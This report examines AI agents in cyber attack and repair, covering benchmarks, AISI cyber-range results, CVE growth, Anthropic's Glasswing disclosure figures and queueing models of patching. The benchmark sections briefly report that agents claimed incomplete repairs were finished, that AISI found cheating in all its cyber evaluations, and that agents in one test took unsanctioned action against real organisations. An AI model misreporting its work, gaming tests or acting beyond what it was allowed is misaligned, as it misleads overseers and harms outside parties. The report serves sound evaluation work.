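The public text used to train a language model may include the notice, exploit and fix for a published flaw, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge therefore wrote most of the test flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones.

In October 2026, Heldt and colleagues used five test environments, each with a program, the setup to run it and a set of checks. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. They built the fifth by altering a communication protocol. None of the flaws had a public solution.

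Seven agent systems each played attacker and defender in every environment, with three hours per task. Attackers had to submit an exploit, and defenders had to submit a repair that kept the program working. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Environment | Mean attack score | Mean repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
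| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

The attack score averaged 0.36 across the five environments, and the repair score averaged 0.19. In environments C and D0, no system earned credit for a repair, even with a hint about where to look in the code. But the two roles had different criteria for success, so the gap in scores doesn't measure exactly how much easier attacking is. The researchers also chose software they knew well, and five environments are too few to represent software in general.

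Whether a system did better at attack or repair also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 in attack and 0.22 in repair, and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, scored 0.59 in attack and 0.32 in repair. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better at repair, scoring 0.13 in attack and 0.23 in repair. In two further environments that tested weaknesses in cryptography, the systems were better at repair than at attack.

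Heldt and colleagues ran a separate comparison on 209 memory flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of them and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older OpenAI model, exploited 161 and repaired 175, though the difference between those two counts could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only 3 more.

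GPT-5.5 scored 96% on public flaws, while the average attack score in a separate test on nonpublic flaws was 0.36. The two tests used different models, tasks and scoring, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to memory of the public flaws and how much to difficulty. Because the nonpublic flaws are secret, other researchers cannot rerun that test without special access.

The agents often reported that a repair was complete when it wasn't. Of the 12 nonpublic repairs that agents reported as complete and that had a known score, 9 received less than full credit. Asking for a more thorough self-review seldom helped. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, Heldt and colleagues compared general instructions for reviewing a repair with more structured ones. In eight of nine pairs of runs, both runs got the same score. In the other pair, the score rose from 0 with the general instructions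 to 0.83 with the structured ones.

### Repairs under further attack

An attacker whose exploit stops working can look for another way in. To test this, Heldt and colleagues had agents take turns attacking and repairing the same program. The attacker could read the defender's patch and, in some cases, already had an exploit for the original flaw.

The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code. A patch that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, so the attacker did not necessarily get around a sound repair in all 115. The researchers examined only five rounds closely. In one of these, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way past it.

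The experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an attack score of only 0.13 in the main test, so skill alone is unlikely to have produced 115 wins. Broken repairs and the attacker's ability to see the patch probably account for many of them.

A second measurement excludes repairs that failed immediately. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 periods in which the original exploit no longer worked and nobody had changed the code since. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit succeeded. Some of these periods covered half-finished work, so the figure for final repairs could be lower. But the attackers may have missed exploits that would have worked.

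Mayoral-Vilches cites 23 attack-and-defence contests as evidence that AI agents can be better at defence than attack. Defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But when a successful defence also had to keep the service available and prevent every intrusion, the two sides did not differ significantly. The percentages match 25 and 13 out of 46, which would fit two attempts per contest, so the sample was probably small.

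Mayoral-Vilches also reports that a defender running CAI, the agent system used in the contests, contained attacks on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower that fully compromised the same machines when they were undefended. He works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and benefits if customers believe that such agents can defend them. Independent researchers have more reason than the company to look for attacks that such a defender would miss.

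In both the contests and the rounds run by Heldt and colleagues, agents did much better at stopping a particular attack than at keeping a working program safe from every attack.

### AISI's simulated networks

Most intrusions need more than one flaw. An attacker has to enter a machine, learn what it connects to, obtain passwords and move to other machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI agents can do this on cyber ranges, which are controlled networks that simulate real systems.

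One test range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

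*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With only ten attempts per version, luck could explain the difference from the earlier version. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in the first results, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in AISI's May figures.

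These networks were easy targets because the models started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, an alarm at the third step might let defenders stop the attack before the remaining 29.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose security design had passed a review. The builders had planted no route for an attacker, so the models had to find one themselves.

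AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

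The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but still no security team. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and one of Windows' password protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users.

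The machines' patches dated from before September 2026, so an up-to-date copy of the network might have held out longer. Researchers could test this by running the same models against two copies that differ only in their patches. That would show how much quick patching protects a network from an agent that can look for new flaws.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

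### Doubling times

To measure progress, AISI estimates how long each task in a set of cyber exercises would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a length of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate (2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times) and about 94 minutes at the second (2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9 times). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

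Only six of the tasks behind the estimate take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. For more than half of the full set, AISI used experts' estimates of how long the tasks take instead of timing people. Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check doesn't make the estimate reliable once models can solve the longest tasks available.

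AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text) to compare old and new models fairly. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length. The published figures therefore understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens.

Models sometimes pass a test without using the skill it was meant to measure. This can happen when the test checks only the final answer. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in one routine test agents took unsanctioned action against real organisations.

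Criminals may soon have similar abilities without safeguards. AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, a downloadable model could match it between January and April 2027.

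### From a tested repair to a patched machine

In a repair test, the agent succeeds as soon as its patch passes the checks on one copy of the program. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

Outside the laboratory, organisations still have to install the patch on their machines, and Verizon found that completed repairs took a median of 43 days. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, which they cannot achieve by writing patches faster alone.

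Attackers face obstacles outside the laboratory too. They have to get into the network, avoid detection and find a model that will carry out their instructions. But they need only one machine that still has the flaw, and a real defender may have many machines to patch. In the experiment by Heldt and colleagues, the defender had a single copy of the program to protect.

A more realistic test would give the defending agent a few hundred simulated machines, with fixed restart times, old software and some devices missing from the inventory. Researchers could then count how many machines the attacker can still break into a month after the agent writes its patch.

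## AI-driven discovery and patching in 2026

In 2026, AI models made it easy to search code for vulnerabilities, but people still did most of the checking and repair. The number of published flaws more than doubled. Large companies that searched their own code repaired far more flaws than before, while many volunteer projects could not keep up with the reports they received. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI, because there is no comparison group and other things changed during the same months.

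### Over 100,000 CVE entries

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 on the afternoon of 13 November. CVE.ICU, a site that tracks the catalogue, counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Most of the growth came after June. VulnCheck counted roughly 35,000 entries in the first half of the year, or about 5,900 a month. The other 65,000 appeared in the next four and a half months, at more than 14,000 a month.

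The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, initially forecast close to 60,000 CVEs for 2026, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, as Computer Weekly reported. In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). But the pace since July would bring the total to about 120,000 by the end of December.

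The number of flaws fixed in software companies' own updates grew even faster. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier, and that one Chrome update fixed 433, up from 11. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's July release fixed 622 flaws, while Business Standard gives 642, nearly five times the July 2025 figure. Clubic reports that Microsoft fixed more than a thousand in November and even more in October.

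### What the totals include

The number of CVEs depends partly on how organisations keep their records. FIRST says that GitHub and VulnCheck inflated the 2026 count by adding old flaws that had never received an entry. The amount of software has also grown, and some open-source projects received serious security attention for the first time. On the other hand, AI assistants now write many small single-use programs, whose flaws seldom reach any catalogue.

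The Linux kernel developers assign CVE numbers unusually freely. jericho.blog (2026) explains that they know some of their entries are not vulnerabilities, but number them anyway because any bug might turn out to be one. They often publish nothing for days or weeks and then release a large batch. Epoch AI (2026) dates this practice to February 2024, so it cannot by itself explain a jump in 2026.

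Linux had 2,308 vulnerability entries in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft, according to the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh). He suspects that other vendors report only the flaws they choose to. If he is right, a vendor that starts reporting more of its flaws will look as though its software has become less secure.

Entries also arrive in batches, so daily or weekly totals are poor evidence of a trend. VulnCheck's blog gave the year's total as 93,450 on 9 November, and VulnCheck's count four days later was nearly 6,800 higher. Microsoft's monthly release fell between the two dates, and the earlier figure may already have been a few days old.

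### How much of the increase came from AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that AI search accounts for most of the increase, but formal credits support only a small part of that claim. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with any AI tool, about 3% of the entries published in those months.

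Vulnerability credits miss much of AI's contribution because they usually name a person or company, not the tool. For example, Google reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws itself, and its director of engineering for Chrome attributed the speed of discovery to better AI models and more investment in using them. A list of AI discoveries could still omit all 401.

The timing offers some support, as Epoch AI notes that reports jumped at about the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. But few people had access to that model, and other companies' models were improving too. The true share due to AI is probably well above 3%, though nobody has measured it.

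### Glasswing, from candidate to patch

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for using AI to find flaws in important software before attackers can do so with similar models. It began in April, when about 50 partners received access to the Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing the model.

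Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for each step from suspected flaw to repair. The counts below are from the same date, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
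| Candidates from the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Patched | 97 |

Reviewers confirmed 90.8% of the candidates they checked, but this rate may not apply to the other 21,119. Echo, a security company that analysed the figures, doubts that Anthropic chose the reviewed candidates at random. Anthropic's own figures support this doubt, since people had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical, but only about 150 of the 16,817 it rated lower.

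The model also overestimated severity. Among the 27 flaws that had both a public advisory and a CVE number, it rated 13 too high and one too low. Only one of the eight flaws it rated "critical" kept that rating. The model reported that a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks between programs, could let an attacker control other customers' work. The maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Such conditions depend on how people set up the software, which its source code may not reveal.

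Much of the delay came before maintainers learned of the flaws. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 467 of them to maintainers. Some of the rest may already have been fixed, since Anthropic checks for an existing fix before it writes a report. Anthropic said 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were still waiting for disclosure. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

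### Twenty-five flaws a day against one and a half repairs

Tuskira, a security company, calculated from the May figures that the programme produced about 25 verified vulnerabilities a day while maintainers repaired about 1.5, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. These rates are averages based on 1,596 reports and 97 patches over nine weeks.

However, most of the 25 reports a day were not verified. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without outside review because the maintainers had asked for every report. The reviewed reports averaged about seven a day.

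The figure of 1.5 is a lower bound on repairs because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch by searching the project's code. Many of the reports were also too recent for a repair to be due. Suppose 25 reports arrive each day and maintainers fix each reported flaw exactly 59 days later. After 63 days they would have fixed only the flaws reported in the first four days, about 100, even though they would eventually fix every one. The May ratio could therefore reflect either this kind of delay or a backlog that will keep growing.

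Later figures show that maintainers had fallen well behind by November, unless they made hundreds of repairs that Anthropic never noticed. By then, every report sent by May was more than five months old. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 findings as fixed on 2 November, and a count published at the end of the month gave 629. Even 629, which includes repairs of flaws reported since May, equals only 39% of the number of reports sent by May.

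### The ledger in November

VulnCheck has compared successive versions of the ledger.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

VulnCheck also gives 1,670 duplicates for November, but only 1,654 is consistent with the other categories. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, thinks 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings look like a staggering failure. Only 15 of those fixes were new since September.

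The ledger's count of fixes is probably too low, however. Garrity himself found 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, twice the ledger's count, and vendors normally publish an entry when a fix is ready. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects at the end of November, and that 629 of those vulnerabilities had confirmed patches.

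The two counts appear to describe nearly the same set of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) divides the 2 November ledger into 4,866 reported flaws and 217 fixed ones, a total of 5,083. Maintainers are unlikely to have repaired 412 flaws in four weeks after repairing 15 in the previous eight, so Anthropic had most likely been missing earlier repairs. If so, maintainers had by then patched about 12% of the flaws, compared with the 4% that the ledger implied.

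Some flaws recorded as duplicates may also have been repaired. Garrity thinks that when flaws are left waiting, somebody else is increasingly likely to find and fix them first, and Anthropic gets no credit for those repairs. But a duplicate could also be a flaw that Anthropic's own scans found twice, or one that others have reported but nobody has fixed.

Organisations repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic explains that these customers could change the code directly, while open-source repairs usually go through volunteers and a disclosure process. Companies can also pay for more labour. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

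### Less time before publication

Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadlines for reports sent from 1 January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will disclose high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. Maintainers who have already missed the old deadline for a serious flaw will get another 30 days.

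Anthropic argues that the old deadline assumed two researchers would rarely find the same flaw, and that this assumption no longer holds. Duplicates make up 23% of the findings listed in its ledger, nearly twice the rate Herr and colleagues found in 2017, though the two studies define duplicates differently. By Rescorla's reasoning, a higher chance of rediscovery strengthens the case for disclosure, because keeping a flaw quiet gives less protection.

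The counterargument is that owners still install patches slowly. Verizon found that the median completed repair took 43 days, so the new rule will give attackers useful details of many flaws before half of those repairs are finished. According to KIberblick, CrowdStrike observed that 88% of attacks using a published demonstration exploit began within 48 hours of its publication. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

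Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that nobody has reviewed, which make up most of what the company's scanners now produce.

### The work on curl and Linux

Maintainers now check more of the candidate vulnerabilities themselves. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches a project's code and sends the unreviewed results to its maintainers.

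By November, the developers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast range of products, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports. They confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected the other 19. The 24% confirmation rate is far below the 94.2% that Anthropic claims for its reviewed findings. People have searched curl's code heavily for years, so the easy flaws may be gone, and its developers may also use a stricter definition of a vulnerability than the outside firms do.

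The curl project was already short of time. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the rate of security reports had doubled within a year. In January he had ended the programme that paid people for reports, because AI-generated ones were overwhelming his team. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help to assess and repair the flaws. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years concerned such flaws. Attackers can now read about them before a repair exists, but Stenberg evidently considers them minor enough to take that risk.

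The Linux kernel has far more developers, but they also struggled. In May its creator, Linus Torvalds, complained that the private list for security reports had become unmanageable, with "enormous duplication" from people finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Kundu in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*. Reviewing each duplicate takes time but doesn't make the kernel any safer.

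Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports that kernel developers were fixing about 2,000 CVE entries in each release by October. A release takes nine or ten weeks, so this is more than twice the rate of the first half of the year. Developers also removed drivers for old hardware that drew many reports and had few users. Deleting a driver is the surest way to remove its flaws, but anyone who still needs it has to stay on an older kernel.

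### A catalogue without details, and two widely shared languages

The public catalogues had the same shortage of reviewers. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, and scanners use these details to match flaws to machines. NIST moved about 29,000 backlogged entries to a "Not Scheduled" category, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The entries remain public, but a company that relies on the database alone may not learn that one of them affects its software.

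CISA's June directive replaced fixed repair deadlines for federal agencies with deadlines based on risk, including how much control a flaw gives an attacker. The limit for the most dangerous cases is three days. In the worst case, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in, according to KIberblick.

This kind of ranking works only if owners know where the affected software is, which is hard to track for a component as common as a programming language. The PHP flaws of 21 October led to an international rush to patch, and some commentators called the month "Black October". In the week of 17 November, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Java. Hendrix and Faler present it as another flaw found by AI, and cite The New York Times for the estimate that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java.

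One fix to PHP or Java can protect many programs, but each owner has to find every copy, including those bundled in other products. As with Log4Shell, some owners will have to wait for several suppliers to update their products. AI search may have found these flaws before most attackers did, but it did little to shorten that wait.

### The November outages

Within a week of the 100,000th entry, several large computer systems failed, and some politicians blamed hurried patching.

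More patches could plausibly cause more failures, even if everyone tested them as carefully as before. Li and Paxson estimated that about 5% of open-source security fixes introduce a new error. At that rate, a monthly release with 1,000 fixes would contain about 50 faulty ones, while a release with 130, roughly Microsoft's total for July 2025, would contain six or seven. Administrators who hurry will also test less, which would add to the failures.

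Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes", not from a coordinated attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each had a different cause. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes both men, but neither quotation mentions security patches. Gioino's *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner did blame the rush to patch.

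The organisations themselves gave these explanations, where they gave any.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Outlook and Teams, in more than 70 countries | None in these reports |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | All US flights grounded | New network equipment overwhelmed an older system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking | A "software bug" |
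| 17 November | Apple | Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store | A faulty internal update |

The aviation failure began during a hardware upgrade, when contractors replaced old copper wire and installed a new router. Apple's update could have been a security patch, and so could the change that caused Chase's bug, if there was one, but neither company said so. The National Security Agency also had an outage. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

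Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints about online services, received 6.4 million reports from the United States in seven days, four times the usual number. Mark Giles, research director at its parent company, Ookla, thought the timing was largely a coincidence. The site normally records slightly more than one large outage a week, defined as one that draws over 50,000 US reports in a day, but it recorded four in those seven days. If large outages occurred independently at a rate of 1.1 a week, a week with at least four would happen about once a year by chance.

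Outages cluster more than that in practice, since two other weeks in the previous year had more than four. Excluding the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and British data have also become less common since about 2022. But the data don't show what causes an outage, so patches could have caused some of them.

Microsoft released more fixes in October than in November, and companies were rushing to patch PHP, yet Downdetector recorded few large outages in October. This suggests that hurried patching was not a major cause of the November outages. Patches may still have broken many smaller systems in unreported incidents, and an administrator who has just read about the November outages may reasonably wait longer before installing the next patch.

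### Whether the surge has peaked

Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains a part of the kernel called BPF, told Linus Torvalds that BPF was receiving more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. Torvalds thought that the situation might be starting to improve but that most other parts of the kernel had not reached this point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026). The Register went further than his remark when it reported on 9 November that he saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

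Receiving more fixes than reports helps BPF's maintainers, because other people are now doing more of the repair work. But the ratio is weak evidence of how many flaws remain in BPF, since it would also rise if people found the same number of flaws as before but began sending patches instead of reports.

There was no sign of a decline in the following weeks. Torvalds called the test version of 22 November "huge". Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026) reports that two days later he received 41,197 new lines for ext4, the part of Linux that stores files on many computers. About 38,000 of the changed lines were in test files, which should make later repairs safer. But AI had written most of the bug fixes, and Torvalds replied that both people and AI still add bugs when they repair old ones. He argued that a flaw that has stayed hidden for years is usually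 subtle, so the repair is easy to get wrong.

Attackers' use of flaws had not declined either. In June, FIRST expected the load on teams that patch live systems to remain steady for the rest of the year. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, 45% more than its figure for 2025.

If the number of new CVE entries falls, there may be fewer flaws left to find, or reviewers may not have had time to process them all. FIRST warns that a dip often means only that people were ill or on holiday. Suppose a project publishes 40 entries one month and 20 the next. If its developers searched just as hard but found half as many flaws, the supply their tools can find is probably shrinking. But the count would also drop to 20 if they found as many flaws as before and half the reviewers were away, leaving the other 20 flaws in a queue.

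The length of the queue of unreviewed candidates helps to tell these cases apart. Glasswing's queue grew from about 21,000 in May to about 23,000 in October. New findings also came in faster, rising from about 29 a day between May and September to more than 200 a day between September and November. These rates are rough because Anthropic updates its ledger in occasional batches. They show that its tools were not running out of suspected flaws overall, but the programme had also expanded to more projects, so a single project scanned in April might have far fewer left.

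To find out, researchers would have to search the same code repeatedly with the same model and budget, and have a fixed number of people check a random sample of the results. A fall in confirmed flaws per scan would mean that the model was running out of flaws it could find. If a different model then found many more, the first had reached the limit of its ability while many flaws remained.

Another sign that the stock of old flaws is running down would be a growing share of discoveries in recently written code. Google could check this in Chrome, where it finds most of the flaws itself and employs the people who repair them, so a shortage of volunteers would be less likely to distort the result.

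## Models of the race between attack and repair

Researchers use queues to model flaws arriving faster than they can be repaired, branching processes to model attacks multiplying on each open flaw, and epidemic equations to model a worm spreading from machine to machine. In each model, there is a threshold beyond which repair falls behind and the damage keeps growing until something else limits it. Most of the rates in these models are guesses, so the models are more useful for finding which delays matter than for predicting how many machines attackers will take over.

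### The repair queue

Let a be the number of confirmed flaws that reach a repair team each month, and c the number the team can repair. If a is larger than c, the backlog grows by a − c flaws a month without limit. Delays can be long even when a is smaller than c, because reports arrive in clusters. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and repair times are random, a flaw takes 1/(c − a) months on average from arrival to repair. For a team that can repair 100 flaws a month, this average is three days if 90 arrive each month and a month if 99 arrive.

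Faster searching need not push a above c permanently. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) treats undiscovered flaws as a pool that programmers keep refilling. AI search multiplies the rate of discovery by k, which also drains the pool faster. In the long run, people can't find flaws faster than programmers add them.

However, the long run can take many years to arrive. Suppose programmers add 10 flaws a month and people find 1% of the undiscovered ones each month. The number of undiscovered flaws settles at 1,000, and the repair team receives 10 reports a month and can repair 15 flaws. AI search then raises the monthly discovery rate to 5%. Reports jump to 50 a month and slowly fall back towards 10 as the number of undiscovered flaws shrinks to 200. The repair backlog grows for about three and a half years, to roughly 490 flaws, and takes another ten years to clear. If the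 team could repair 30 flaws a month, the backlog would peak at about 120 and clear in under three years.

The unreviewed findings that piled up in Project Glasswing in 2026 might be the start of either such a surge or a permanent mismatch, which look the same at first.

### Overloaded triage and connected systems

Faghani also assumes that an overloaded team gets worse at triage, which means deciding which reports are urgent. Let L be the number of reports that arrive divided by the number the team can assess, and v its sensitivity to overload. Above L = 1, the quality of triage is

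Q = 1 / (1 + v(L − 1)).

If twice as many reports arrive as the team can assess and v is 1, Q drops to one half and the company's exposure in the model doubles. Faghani did not derive this formula from data, but reports that other formulas of a similar shape gave similar results in preliminary checks.

Exposure in the model also depends on how long a flaw stays open after attackers have an exploit. If repair takes 40 days and exploit development takes 30, the flaw is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts exploit development to 10 days, the exposure triples to 30 days, even though repair still takes 40.

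An intruder can then move from one system to another, and a larger backlog makes this easier. The spread dies out if

κρ < δ,

where δ is the rate at which defenders isolate compromised systems, κ is the general strength of the attack, and ρ measures how well the vulnerable systems are connected. (Mathematically, ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections.) If every system connects to 20 others and an intruder crosses each connection at a rate of 0.02 a day, κρ is 0.4. Defenders then have to isolate a compromised system within 2.5 days on average. If a growing backlog doubles the rate of crossing, they have half as long.

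Faghani simulated 260 systems over 70 time steps, with flaws discovered at eight times the normal rate. A few systems were hubs with many connections. The table gives the average results of 32 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Backlog per system | Compromised share, weighted by importance | Steps until 20% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the repair capacity | 0.33 | 66% | 2.4 |
| Weaken connections by 60% | 0.88 | 83% | 1.8 |
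| Both | 0.34 | 62% | 2.4 |

Faghani claims in the abstract that segmentation, which limits the connections between systems, can reduce the spread more than faster repair in networks with hubs. The results in the table contradict this, since doubling repair capacity did better on every measure than cutting connections by 60%. But they don't show which defence a company should buy, because the two may not cost the same.

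The simulated attack was also extremely strong. With both defences in place, it still compromised a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within the first three of the 70 steps. The formula that updates each system's condition has no term for cleaning up an intrusion, so the compromised share can only rise. Faghani chose the parameters without calibrating them to a real organisation and presents the results as qualitative.

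### Repair capacity in real data

Queueing models fit some real records well. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, fitted one to 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects, using the dates each was reported and fixed from December 2016 to May 2024. They had to divide the record into periods with different repair capacities, because one fixed capacity could not reproduce how the backlog rose and fell.

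They then replayed the same arrivals with a program that adjusted the repair effort to the backlog. The average number of open flaws fell by more than 90% on the same total budget. A real team would probably gain less, because it can't save unused working hours from a quiet month for a busy one. Still, the result suggests that the timing of repair work matters as well as the amount.

Yun and colleagues also speed up attack, defence and the arrival of new flaws by the same factor. In their example, a factor of four quadruples both the new flaws and the exploits per month, so attackers exploit the same share of new flaws as before. If defence does not speed up, exploits per month rise more than sixfold.

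### Attackers gathering on an open flaw

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines a repair queue, which tracks the number of open flaws, with a branching process, which tracks the number of people attacking each one. In a branching process, each member of a population can produce more members. Here the members are attackers, who gather on a flaw until somebody patches it.

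Each active attacker attracts others at rate λ, perhaps by sharing an exploit. Each also exploits the flaw at rate θ and then leaves, so the number of attackers grows at rate λ − θ. Defenders discover a flaw at rate δ. They patch at rate μ while new flaws arrive at rate γ, which leaves an effective patching rate of μ − γ. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ.

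Attack growth therefore has to stay below both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. An infinite expectation means that a few flaws, rather than all of them, stay open so long and attract so many attackers that no finite average exists.

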